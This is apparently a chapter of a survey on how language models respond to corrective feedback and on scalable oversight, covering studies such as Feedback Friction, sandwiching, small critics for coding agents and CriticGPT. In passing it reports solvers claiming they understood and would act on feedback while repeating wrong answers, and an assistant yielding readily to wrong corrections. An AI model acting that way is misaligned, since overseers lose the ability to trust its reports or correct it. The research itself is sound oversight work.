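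A model that fails to correct itself might be unable to find the error or unable to fix it. To tell these apart, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, 2023). In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models tested, found the exact step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 52.9% of the time.

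The researchers then told the model where the mistake was and had it continue from there. Accuracy improved on all five tasks, and few answers that had been right became wrong. This suggested that a supervisor only needed to point to the faulty step for the model to correct it, at least on simple puzzles.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more detailed feedback with MINT, a benchmark of 586 tasks in reasoning, coding and moving around a simulated household. Each model had up to five turns, in which it could run Python code, and two chances to submit an answer. In the baseline, a simulated "lazy user" replied only that the answer was wrong. When GPT-4 also gave written advice, success rates rose by 2 to 17 percentage points across the 20 models.

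GPT-4 was a much stronger solver than most of the models it advised. It completed 69.5% of the tasks by itself, compared with 36.2% for GPT-3.5, so its advice could contain much of the solution. But a supervisor didn't have to be a strong solver to help, since CodeLlama 34B also improved GPT-3.5's results despite being far worse at the tasks. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4's comments about as helpful as human ones, which took people an average of 96 seconds each to write.

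### The Feedback Friction experiment

Jiang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of informed hints in 2025. Their solvers were three models from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. They used nine tasks:

- AIME 2024 and MATH-500, two sets of competition mathematics problems
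- TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for facts
- MMLU and MMLU Pro, multiple-choice exams in many subjects
- GPQA, multiple-choice science questions at graduate level
- multiplication of five-digit numbers, once in decimal and once in hexadecimal notation

A solver got up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer it received feedback, and it could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. At the lowest level, the feedback was only a notice that the answer was wrong. At the middle level, a second copy of the solver's model saw the correct answer and wrote an explanation. At the highest level, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the explanation from the same instructions and also saw a worked solution where one was available.

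The program that masked answers in the feedback masked every accepted form of a trivia answer and the letter of the correct multiple-choice option. In decimal multiplication, it also masked the partial products, because a solver could add them to get the answer. In hexadecimal, it masked only the final sum.

Masks of this kind catch exact matches of the answer but not descriptions of it. For example, a hint about a trivia question can describe a person so well that the name is obvious. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write hints for small models, searched its hints for the answer and found four matches, all coincidental, such as a number in a chemical name, but the same search would miss a paraphrase.

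In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, better feedback improved results. Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy was 26.7 percentage points higher on AIME and 10.6 points higher on GPQA with explanations than with the bare notice. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to eight problems.

A supplementary analysis gives a better idea of how much the feedback achieved overall. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 and grouped the questions by how often it was right. These are the results for the questions that it got right less than 10% of the time:

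| Task | Questions | Right at first attempt | Right after repeated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% |
| Decimal multiplication | 360 | 5.0% | 73.1% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% |
| GPQA | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% |

Retrying can't explain most of this improvement. If the solver's average chance of answering a trivia question correctly was about 4.1% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed on at most 34% of the questions. For multiplication, the limit is about 40%. The bare notice may have helped beyond the effect of retrying, but Llama 3.3 clearly benefited a lot from the feedback.

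Even so, every solver left some questions unsolved. After the last round, the Llama models missed an average of about 10 of the 30 AIME problems, 33 of the 500 in MATH-500 and 12 of the 198 in GPQA, judging by the paper's counts of the failures they shared.

To find out why, the researchers read through failed exchanges and sorted the causes into three categories. The feedback could be wrong or unclear, the solver could fail to incorporate good feedback, or something else could be at fault, such as an ambiguous question. They call the second category feedback resistance. OpenAI's o4-mini then applied the categories to all of Claude 3.7's remaining errors on four tasks. With extended thinking, the shares were:

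| Task | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without extended thinking, resistance accounted for between 64.6% and 100%, so longer reasoning made little difference to the pattern.

In one example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. Scout assumed that the points closer to the center form a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The feedback explained that this region has slanted edges, because each one runs midway between the center and a corner. Asked whether it had updated its understanding, Scout said yes and described the slanted edges correctly, but then assumed a square region and answered 1/4 again. The correct answer is 1/2, because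 each slanted edge cuts one quarter of the rectangle in half.

Across all models and tasks, more than 95% of the time solvers said they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time they said they would update their view. A supervisor therefore learns almost nothing by asking a solver whether it sees the problem.

### How far the target accuracy can be trusted

Jiang and colleagues compare their results with a target accuracy, the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The target depends on how many of the remaining errors are the solver's fault. If A is the accuracy after the last round and R is the share of remaining errors due to resistance, then

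target accuracy = A + (1 − A) × R.

For example, if resistance accounted for 62.8% of the remaining errors, as it did for Claude 3.7 on MMLU Pro, a final accuracy of 90% would give a target of 96.3%. On AIME, o4-mini attributed every error to resistance, so the target is 100% and the whole shortfall is counted as the solver's.

The target depends on the accuracy of the labels. Two human annotators checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time, which suggests that it applied the categories as intended. But some of the percentages are based on few errors. The GPQA shares of 85.7% and 14.3%, for example, would result from only seven errors, split six to one.

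More seriously, the resistance category does not separate a solver that ignores a hint from one that tries to follow it and fails. Llama 4 Scout, for example, got 2.2% of five-digit products right on its first attempt. Telling it which step went wrong doesn't make it reliable at arithmetic, and it may well make a new mistake in the next step. On an AIME problem, a solver may drop a wrong approach and still be unable to carry out the right one. The formula treats all these failures as avoidable, so a solver of the same ability might never reach the upper limit it gives, even if that solver tried to follow every hint.

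Giving the supervisor the answer also does not fully remove bad feedback. o4-mini attributed up to 30.8% of the remaining errors by Claude 3.7 with extended thinking to poor feedback. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested this weakness directly. Models struggled to find the first wrong step in students' solutions to school and competition problems, even when given a correct solution. The models included LearnLM, which Google built for teaching, and most of them could easily solve the school problems themselves. A student may use a different method from the one in the correct solution, and the supervisor then still has to work out where the student's method went wrong.

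### Elimination on multiple-choice questions

A solver could score 100% on GPQA, MMLU and MMLU Pro without understanding the hints, so high scores on these benchmarks don't by themselves show that hints help. GPQA and MMLU questions have four options, and MMLU Pro questions have up to ten. With ten attempts and a record of its earlier answers, a solver that never repeated a rejected option would always reach the right one.

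Llama 3.3 answered 108 of the 198 GPQA questions correctly at first and 180 after repeated feedback, so it corrected 72 of its 90 errors. Each question has four options, so never repeating a wrong answer would have corrected all 90. Guessing at random up to nine more times per question would have corrected about 83. Llama 3.3 did worse than random guessing even though it received explanations from a supervisor who knew the answers.

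These results are good evidence that solvers return to answers they have been told are wrong, but poor evidence about whether the content of a hint helps. GPQA is multiple choice, so Maverick's gain of 10.6 points could mean that the model learned some science from the explanations, or just that criticism made it more likely to pick another option. The AIME result is more informative because the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ruling out one wrong answer barely helps.

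### Damage that the design cannot show

In this experiment, the model gets feedback only after a checker has found its answer to be wrong. A right answer ends the exchange, so feedback cannot spoil it and the damage rate is always zero. This design can hide losses in accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' table, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose by 13.9 points when a checker protected its right answers and fell by 34 points when nothing did. Outside the laboratory, nothing protects right answers in this way, and solvers may also yield to false criticism.

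*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a protocol with two conditions. After each submission, the agent gets the same invitation to refine its answer or try a different approach. In one condition, a correct submission ends the attempt, as in the experiments above. In the other, the agent gets the same acknowledgement whether it was right or wrong and has to continue, so it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This second condition would be closer to real supervision if an informed supervisor commented on every answer.

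### Proposed causes of resistance

Of the causes that Jiang and colleagues examined, only the solver's confidence predicted resistance. They measured it by sampling 50 answers and grouping those with the same final result. If pᵢ is the probability of result i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy of the samples is zero when they all agree and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two results. Feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors at low entropy, but corrected between 40% and 80% of them at higher entropy.

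Part of this relationship is built into the measurement, because the researchers took the samples after the solver had seen its wrong answer and the feedback. If all 50 samples still give the same wrong result, the next attempt will almost certainly give it too, so low entropy describes resistance without explaining it. A second measure, based on the probability the model had assigned to the words of its first answer, predicted whether that answer was right but was a poor guide to whether feedback would help. The claim that confident models resist correction is therefore true when confidence means low entropy, but mostly unsupported when it means the probability assigned to the first answer.

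The other candidates did not hold up:

- **Familiar subjects.** A model might cling to what it has often read. Using monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for familiarity, the researchers found no consistent pattern in Llama 3.3's answers to PopQA.
- **Long reasoning.** More steps might leave more room to go astray. But Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it began with fewer right answers.
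- **Particular questions.** Some questions might defeat every solver. The researchers found little overlap between the failures of the three Llama models. On GPQA, 29 questions defeated at least one model and only 2 defeated all three.

The last of these deserves more weight than the researchers gave it. On MMLU Pro, at least one model failed on 163 questions and all three failed on 30, an overlap of 18%. Each model failed on only about 7% of roughly 1,200 questions, so if their failures were unrelated, we would expect all three to fail on fewer than one question. Some questions therefore seem hard to correct whichever of these models attempts them, perhaps because the models learned the same misconception or because the reference answer is doubtful.

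The researchers acknowledge that this still leaves the mechanism unexplained. They also tested whether they could get a solver to stop repeating similar answers. For the two Llama 4 models, they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies at random, by 0.15 after every attempt. The answers became more varied but were rarely more correct.

A second remedy worked better. In each round, the solver produced 25 answers, and a program discarded any whose result the solver had already tried, then picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but did not reach the target. Improvement on multiple-choice questions is expected, because the program eliminates options already tried. With four options, the method can keep failing only if the right one is missing from all 25 answers round after round, even though the solver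 has been given several explanations of why its other choices are wrong. The remedy also uses up to 25 times as much computation as a single retry, and independent sampling would also have improved with that much computation.

### Whether newer models still resist

Models released after Claude 3.7 still fail to correct some errors after good feedback, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment with the strongest models of 2026. The closest match is *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 also left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds with an informed supervisor. In Yen and colleagues' 2026 experiment, about a quarter of the missed requirements were still unmet after feedback from informed critics.

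Some newer results suggest that models are less prone to keep their wrong answers than before. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on multiple-choice questions in two settings. In one, the model never kept a wrong answer, and at low reasoning effort its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 80% after the discussion. In the other, it also readily changed its wrong answers, but the new ones were right about as often as random guesses. Jiang and colleagues' classification could count these new wrong answers as resistance, along with unchanged ones.

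In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 with thinking solved 68% of planning puzzles when given suggestive feedback, the best result of any model tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini each peaked at 18%, when simply prompted again from where they had left off. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, both GPT-5 models did steadily worse as the feedback became more informative.

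A reliable verdict can matter more than an explanation when problems are hard. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, GPT-5 reached 82.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, when it was told truthfully whether its answers were right. It reached 74.5% with feedback from GPT-5 mini, which solved only 62.5% of the problems on its own. On two easier benchmarks, GPT-5 mini's feedback worked slightly better than the truthful verdict.

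The largest recent study has the retry baseline that Jiang and colleagues' main comparison lacked. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested 13 open-weight models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, with each model serving as both solver and supervisor. A checker decided whether an answer was right, and solvers had up to ten attempts. The supervisors did not have the answers in the main runs, so this is not a repeat of the informed design. Average final accuracy was:

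| Task | Retries without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini (rules of unfamiliar languages) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Good feedback added roughly 10 to 17 points to what retries alone achieved. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because the researchers picked the best supervisor for each solver after seeing the results, and when many supervisors are compared, some of the top one's lead will be due to luck. The first attempt after feedback produced 31% to 58% of the total gain, depending on the task, and the first five produced at least 71%.

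Cupiał and colleagues also found that gains varied much more between solvers than between supervisors. GPT-OSS 120B solved more problems than Gemma 4 31B at the first attempt on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually improved much more during the dialogue and finished ahead. This fits the idea that using feedback is a separate skill, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the gains include whatever each solver would have achieved by retrying without hints, and solvers differ in that too.

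In separate runs with the Gemma 4 models, the researchers gave the supervisors an answer or a full solution. This helped on some tasks and with some models, but not in general. They had withheld the answers in the main runs because smaller supervisors tended to reveal the solution.

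## Supervisors weaker than the model they correct

A supervisor that has the correct answer can give good hints even if it could never have found that answer itself, but the weak supervisors discussed here don't have the answer.

A supervisor weaker than the model may still help, as Jin and colleagues argue, if its hints point in a useful direction. Someone who can't solve a geometry problem may still notice that the solution never used one of the given lengths, and the solver can work out the answer from there. The main objection is that spotting an error often takes much of the same skill as solving the problem. A supervisor that finds a wrong proof convincing will approve it. A supervisor can also fall back on advice that fits any answer, such as "check your arithmetic", but a fixed message would work just as well.

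Experiments on coding and reasoning give mixed evidence on whether a weaker supervisor can help. CodeLlama 34B gave useful advice to the much stronger GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o mini's explanations, written without access to the solution, helped less than only telling the model that its answer was wrong.

### People questioning a more knowledgeable assistant

An early experiment with human supervisors, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The design requires a task on which a model has more of the relevant knowledge than ordinary people but does worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts' answers are used only to score the result. People overseeing a very capable future model would be in the same position, except that nobody could score their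 answers.

The model was a chat assistant from Anthropic with 52 billion parameters. One task used exam questions from MMLU. The other used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question, too short to read the story. Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then 100 different ones without it. These are the shares they got right:

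| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants reported that asking for facts and definitions before the answer helped. Some restarted the conversation for each option and asked whether that option was true, which exposed contradictions. For the stories, they asked for a quotation they could look up. They also noticed that the assistant accepted corrections easily, even wrong ones.

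Two features of the design favoured a good result. The participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half. The researchers also left out the best participant in each of the two groups, because both had outperformed the assistant without help. Separately, the participants were sometimes sure of wrong answers. When their combined vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

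Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and proposed a simpler explanation for the MMLU result, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. This strategy could account for the whole gain, because if the participants and the assistant each got 57.2% right and their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 82% of questions. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant on a question were also less likely to get it right. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is ambiguous, since people probably talk longer about hard questions. If the explanation is correct, the gain will disappear once models know everything their supervisors know.

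The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of hints, because the participants gave the final answers. It tested whether people can get a right answer from an unreliable model, and did not measure whether their comments improved the model's own answers.

### A small model criticising a larger one

In June 2026, Jin and colleagues tested small models as supervisors of larger ones. In the first pair, the solver was Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion. This pair worked on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. In the second pair, the solver was Qwen3-8B and the critic was Qwen3-1.7B, both of which reason at length before answering. They worked on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, of which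 the critic alone solved 40.0% and the solver 71.7%.

The procedure has three steps. The solver answers the question, the critic reads the question and the answer and writes a critique, and the solver then writes a revised answer with all of this in view. Neither model learns whether the first answer was right, so the solver revises its right answers too, and the results count any damage along with the repairs. The researchers ran the procedure up to 16 times per question and measured pass@k for the final answers:

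| Task and procedure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, solver alone | 50.5% | 62.1% | 74.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| GPQA, with critiques | 52.0% | 66.7% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| IFEval, solver alone | 61.6% | 68.0% | 72.3% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| IFEval, with critiques | 72.1% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| AIME, solver alone | 71.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
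| AIME, with critiques | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

For someone who wants a single answer, the critiques added 10.5 points on IFEval, 1.5 points on GPQA (about three questions) and 3.3 points on AIME (two problems).

To see how much the quality of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues took one critique per question from the first k runs and attached it to all k first answers. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the "worst" had done the opposite, and a third condition picked one at random. With 16 answers from Phi-4, the results were:

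| Critique | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Written for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On GPQA, the results fall in the order one would expect if a critique's content matters. Jin and colleagues conclude that a good critique contains guidance that helps with other attempts at the same question. Another possible explanation is that some of the best critiques named the right option. Identifying the best critique requires the answer key, so this condition shows what good selection could achieve, not what a weak supervisor would.

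The IFEval results are harder to explain. Even with the worst critiques, the solver kept 10.2 of the 12.9 points gained, so most of the improvement did not depend on a good critique. Some of the "worst" critiques may have been ordinary, because for many questions no critique had spoiled a right answer. The solver may also have benefited just from rereading the instructions.

Small differences between these conditions deserve little weight. With k = 1 there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst conditions should score the same. But on IFEval they range from 68.3% to 73.8%, so something other than the choice of critique can shift the results by several points.

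### The same comparison at equal numbers of generations

Every answer with a critique requires two generations by the solver, the first answer and the revision. A budget that pays for k of them would also pay for 2k fresh answers. This table gives the pass@k of the critique procedure minus the solver's own pass@2k, in percentage points:

| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
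| GPQA | −10.1 | −8.1 | −4.0 | +2.5 |
| IFEval | +4.1 | +7.4 | +9.1 | +10.2 |
| AIME | −6.7 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

The critiques still win at every budget on IFEval, but at none on AIME and only at the largest on GPQA, by five questions.

One fault in this comparison is that it is unfair to the critiques. The solver alone gets credit if any of its 2k answers is right, while the critique procedure gets credit only if one of its k final answers is right, because its first drafts aren't counted. For someone who can't check the answers, accuracy on a single answer is the more relevant comparison, and there critiques score slightly higher on GPQA and AIME.

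High values of k cause a different problem on GPQA. With four options per question, random guessing would reach a pass@8 of 90% and a pass@16 of 99%, better than Phi-4 scored with or without critiques. At these values of k, more varied answers can raise the score, and critiques may well add variety by prompting the solver to change its answer.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the solver revises its first answer without a critique, which would settle most of this. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) included such a control when it trained OpenAI models to summarise texts, criticise the summaries and revise them. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only if the model first wrote several critiques and kept the one it scored highest. Generating several revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to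 work better than using critiques. The model criticised its own summaries, so the result may not carry over to weaker critics, but it shows that revising without a critique can produce much of the improvement.

Other designs provide some evidence that the content of critiques matters. Before a solver answers a question, *CritICL* (2026) gives it critiques of a small model's mistakes on related questions. Generic critiques and critiques matched at random to types of mistake both helped less. These critiques are advance warnings, though, and do not respond to anything the solver has written.

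### Training the solver on filtered critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained solvers to benefit from critiques without needing them at the time of use. In each cycle of their method, on-policy critique distillation, the current solver writes eight answers to each training question, the weak critic comments on each answer, and the solver revises. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique counts as relevant and useful under a rubric.

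The training step then uses the solver as its own teacher. Let x be the question, y the solver's original answer and f the critique. At each position t in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it, y₍<t₎. It does this once with the critique in view and once without. Training minimises the distance between the two, averaged over the kept examples:

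loss = average of Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. Training adjusts only the first distribution and keeps the second fixed, so the model learns to write what it would have written with the critique, even when the critique is absent.

For instruction-following, the researchers trained Phi-4 on 2,500 examples with critiques from Phi-4-mini. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level at the end of training. For science questions, they trained the basic version of Qwen3-4B with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B on 129 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set and tested it on 121 others. Average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the last round. The reported gain of 4.5 points is measured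 at the peak, which the researchers picked using the test questions, so the real improvement in reasoning is probably smaller.

The bigger problem is that the filter needs the correct answers, which a real weak supervisor doesn't have. Jin and colleagues motivate their method with tasks for which reliable answers may be unavailable, but anyone who can run the filter could also train the solver directly on which answers are right. The filter also doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong, so it keeps critiques that left a right answer alone. One can't tell how much the critiques contributed without a comparison to training on the same correct answers with no critiques. A version that used only the rubric to decide which critiques to keep would be a fairer test of weak supervision.

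### Small critics for coding agents

Coding agents work in many steps, so a supervisor can intervene before the work is finished. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise six larger agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the record so far and comments on errors such as repeating a failed command or pursuing the wrong goal. It is instructed not to propose code. When an agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic also urges it to submit its work.

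In one case, an agent tried to add a method to a file with a text-editing command that inserted another copy each time it ran. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the file another way. The agent then fixed the bug.

The researchers tested all six agents on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. They also tried the same small model as a critic before training, which shows how much comes from the interruptions and the reminder to submit:

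| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

The better of the two trained critics produced gains of 5.6 to 16.0 points, all statistically significant. Some of the improvement came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36% of cases without a critic and in 79% with one. But GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini nearly always submitted a patch even without a critic, and they still improved by 14.4 and 9.2 points.

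These results suggest that a vague hint can be enough. Midway through training, an LLM judge rated 29% of the small critic's advice as right and specific, 53% as right but vague, and 18% as wrong. Critics at that stage already improved all six agents.

However, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the critiques that the critics first learned to imitate, and later chose between the 4B critic's own attempts. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can give useful advice, but not that a weak supervisor could have worked out what good advice is.

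Gandhi and colleagues also show that detailed advice can give the agent part of the solution. With Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B fixed 26.8% of the bugs when the advice was kept general and 40.6% when it was allowed to be detailed. In a sample of 50 bugs, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch from the detailed advice in 23 cases, compared with one case for general advice. Small critics trained on detailed advice did slightly worse than those trained on general advice, probably because they couldn't write reliable code for the agent to copy.

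In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used even smaller supervisors, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Before the agent takes each action, the supervisor can allow it, block it and suggest a correction, or pause to ask a person for missing information.

To create training data, GPT-5.5 went through recorded coding sessions and marked the points where an intervention would have helped. Human reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed. A model with 30 billion parameters then learned to make these judgments with a view of what had happened after each action, and the small supervisors learned from both the labels and this teacher, without seeing the later events. The tests used SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 bugs:

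| Agent | Alone | With 0.6B supervisor | With 1.7B supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | not reported | 66% |

There are so few bugs that each one changes the score by two points. Qwen3-Coder fixed 15 bugs without the interventions and 22 with them, gaining eight and losing one. If the interventions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 30 to 33, which could easily be chance.

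An engineering test in the same paper shows how unstable the results are. Zhao and colleagues stored and reused intermediate results to save computation, which should have barely changed the supervisor's decisions. Only 13 of the 896 decisions they checked came out differently, yet Qwen3-Coder fixed just 18 bugs in that run, losing more than half of the gain. It also fixed 18 when the researchers hid later events from the teacher, so we can't be sure that hindsight explains the difference.

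The researchers judged 109 of the supervisor's 242 interventions to be helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. An untrained supervisor of the same size helped much less. When it checked every action, the model it supervised fixed one bug that it had failed to fix alone. When it gave advice every five steps, the model again fixed one such bug but failed on six that it had fixed alone.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 4B critic from *Steer, Don't Solve*. With its hints, Qwen3-Coder fixed 28% of the bugs, one bug fewer than without them. Such a small difference hardly contradicts the gains that Gandhi and colleagues found on 500 bugs, especially as they did not test Qwen3-Coder.

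On a second set of 100 tasks with important details removed, the 1.7B supervisor raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 23% to 33% and Sonnet 4.6's from 58% to 61%. On these tasks, a simulated user with the full task description answered questions whenever the supervisor paused the work, so some of the help came from that user.

### AI critics that help people find errors

A person too weak to supervise a model alone may do better with help from an AI critic. Saunders and colleagues tested this by asking people to list the flaws in short summaries, with or without eight critiques suggested by a model. Some summaries had a deliberate flaw that their writers had tried to hide. People found it 45% of the time with the suggestions and 27% without them. The suggestions did not make people careless, since the writers accepted about the same share of the reported flaws in each condition (71% and 73%).

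They also found that a model's yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer had flaws was a better guide for choosing between two answers than the flaws it could describe. This gap did not shrink as models grew. A critic may therefore detect that something is wrong and still fail to write a useful hint about it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs, and trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write reviews that programmers rated highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, programmers preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases.

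CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. People who started from its draft wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT. They did not find more problems than CriticGPT alone, so they contributed mainly by removing bad criticism.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, people agreed 24% of the time that the problem was substantial. A second person working without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers as having a substantial problem. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

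McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models after training, but did not test this assumption because of the cost. Their tests, like Saunders and colleagues' tests with people, measured error detection, and neither group sent the improved reviews back to the solver.

Newer trials with people have been less encouraging. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Participants knew it was usually right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, a simple procedure similar to debate. This helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

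*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with people who review the work of AI agents. The researchers designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a clearer success in fact-checking. An AI checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Gemini and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human checkers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and accuracy rose to 91.3% when they also saw the search results and quotations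 the AI had found.

Showing human checkers the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As the checkers gained practice, seeing only the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

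## Wrong hints and correct answers abandoned

A supervisor who can't check an answer will sometimes object to a correct one, and the solver may then abandon it. The damage rate, the share of correct first answers that become wrong after feedback, helps determine whether such a supervisor does more good than harm.

### When feedback lowers accuracy

Let a be the solver's accuracy at the first attempt, r its repair rate and d its damage rate. If every answer gets feedback, the wrong answers yield (1 − a)r new right ones, and the right answers lose ad. Accuracy therefore changes by

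net change = (1 − a)r − ad.

In an invented example, feedback repairs 40% of a solver's wrong answers (r = 0.40) and damages 5% of its right ones (d = 0.05). A solver that starts at 80% accuracy gains 8 points from repairs and loses 4 to damage, a net gain of 4 points. A solver that starts at 95% gains 2 points and loses 4.75, a net loss of 2.75. The two effects cancel when the starting accuracy a equals r/(r + d), about 0.89 here. Feedback becomes riskier as solvers improve because they have fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose. At 95%, a solver has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the repair rate must be 19 times the damage rate to break even.

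A supervisor can reduce the risk by commenting only on answers it suspects. Let h be its hit rate, the share of wrong answers it comments on, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it comments on. Then

net change = (1 − a)hr − afd.

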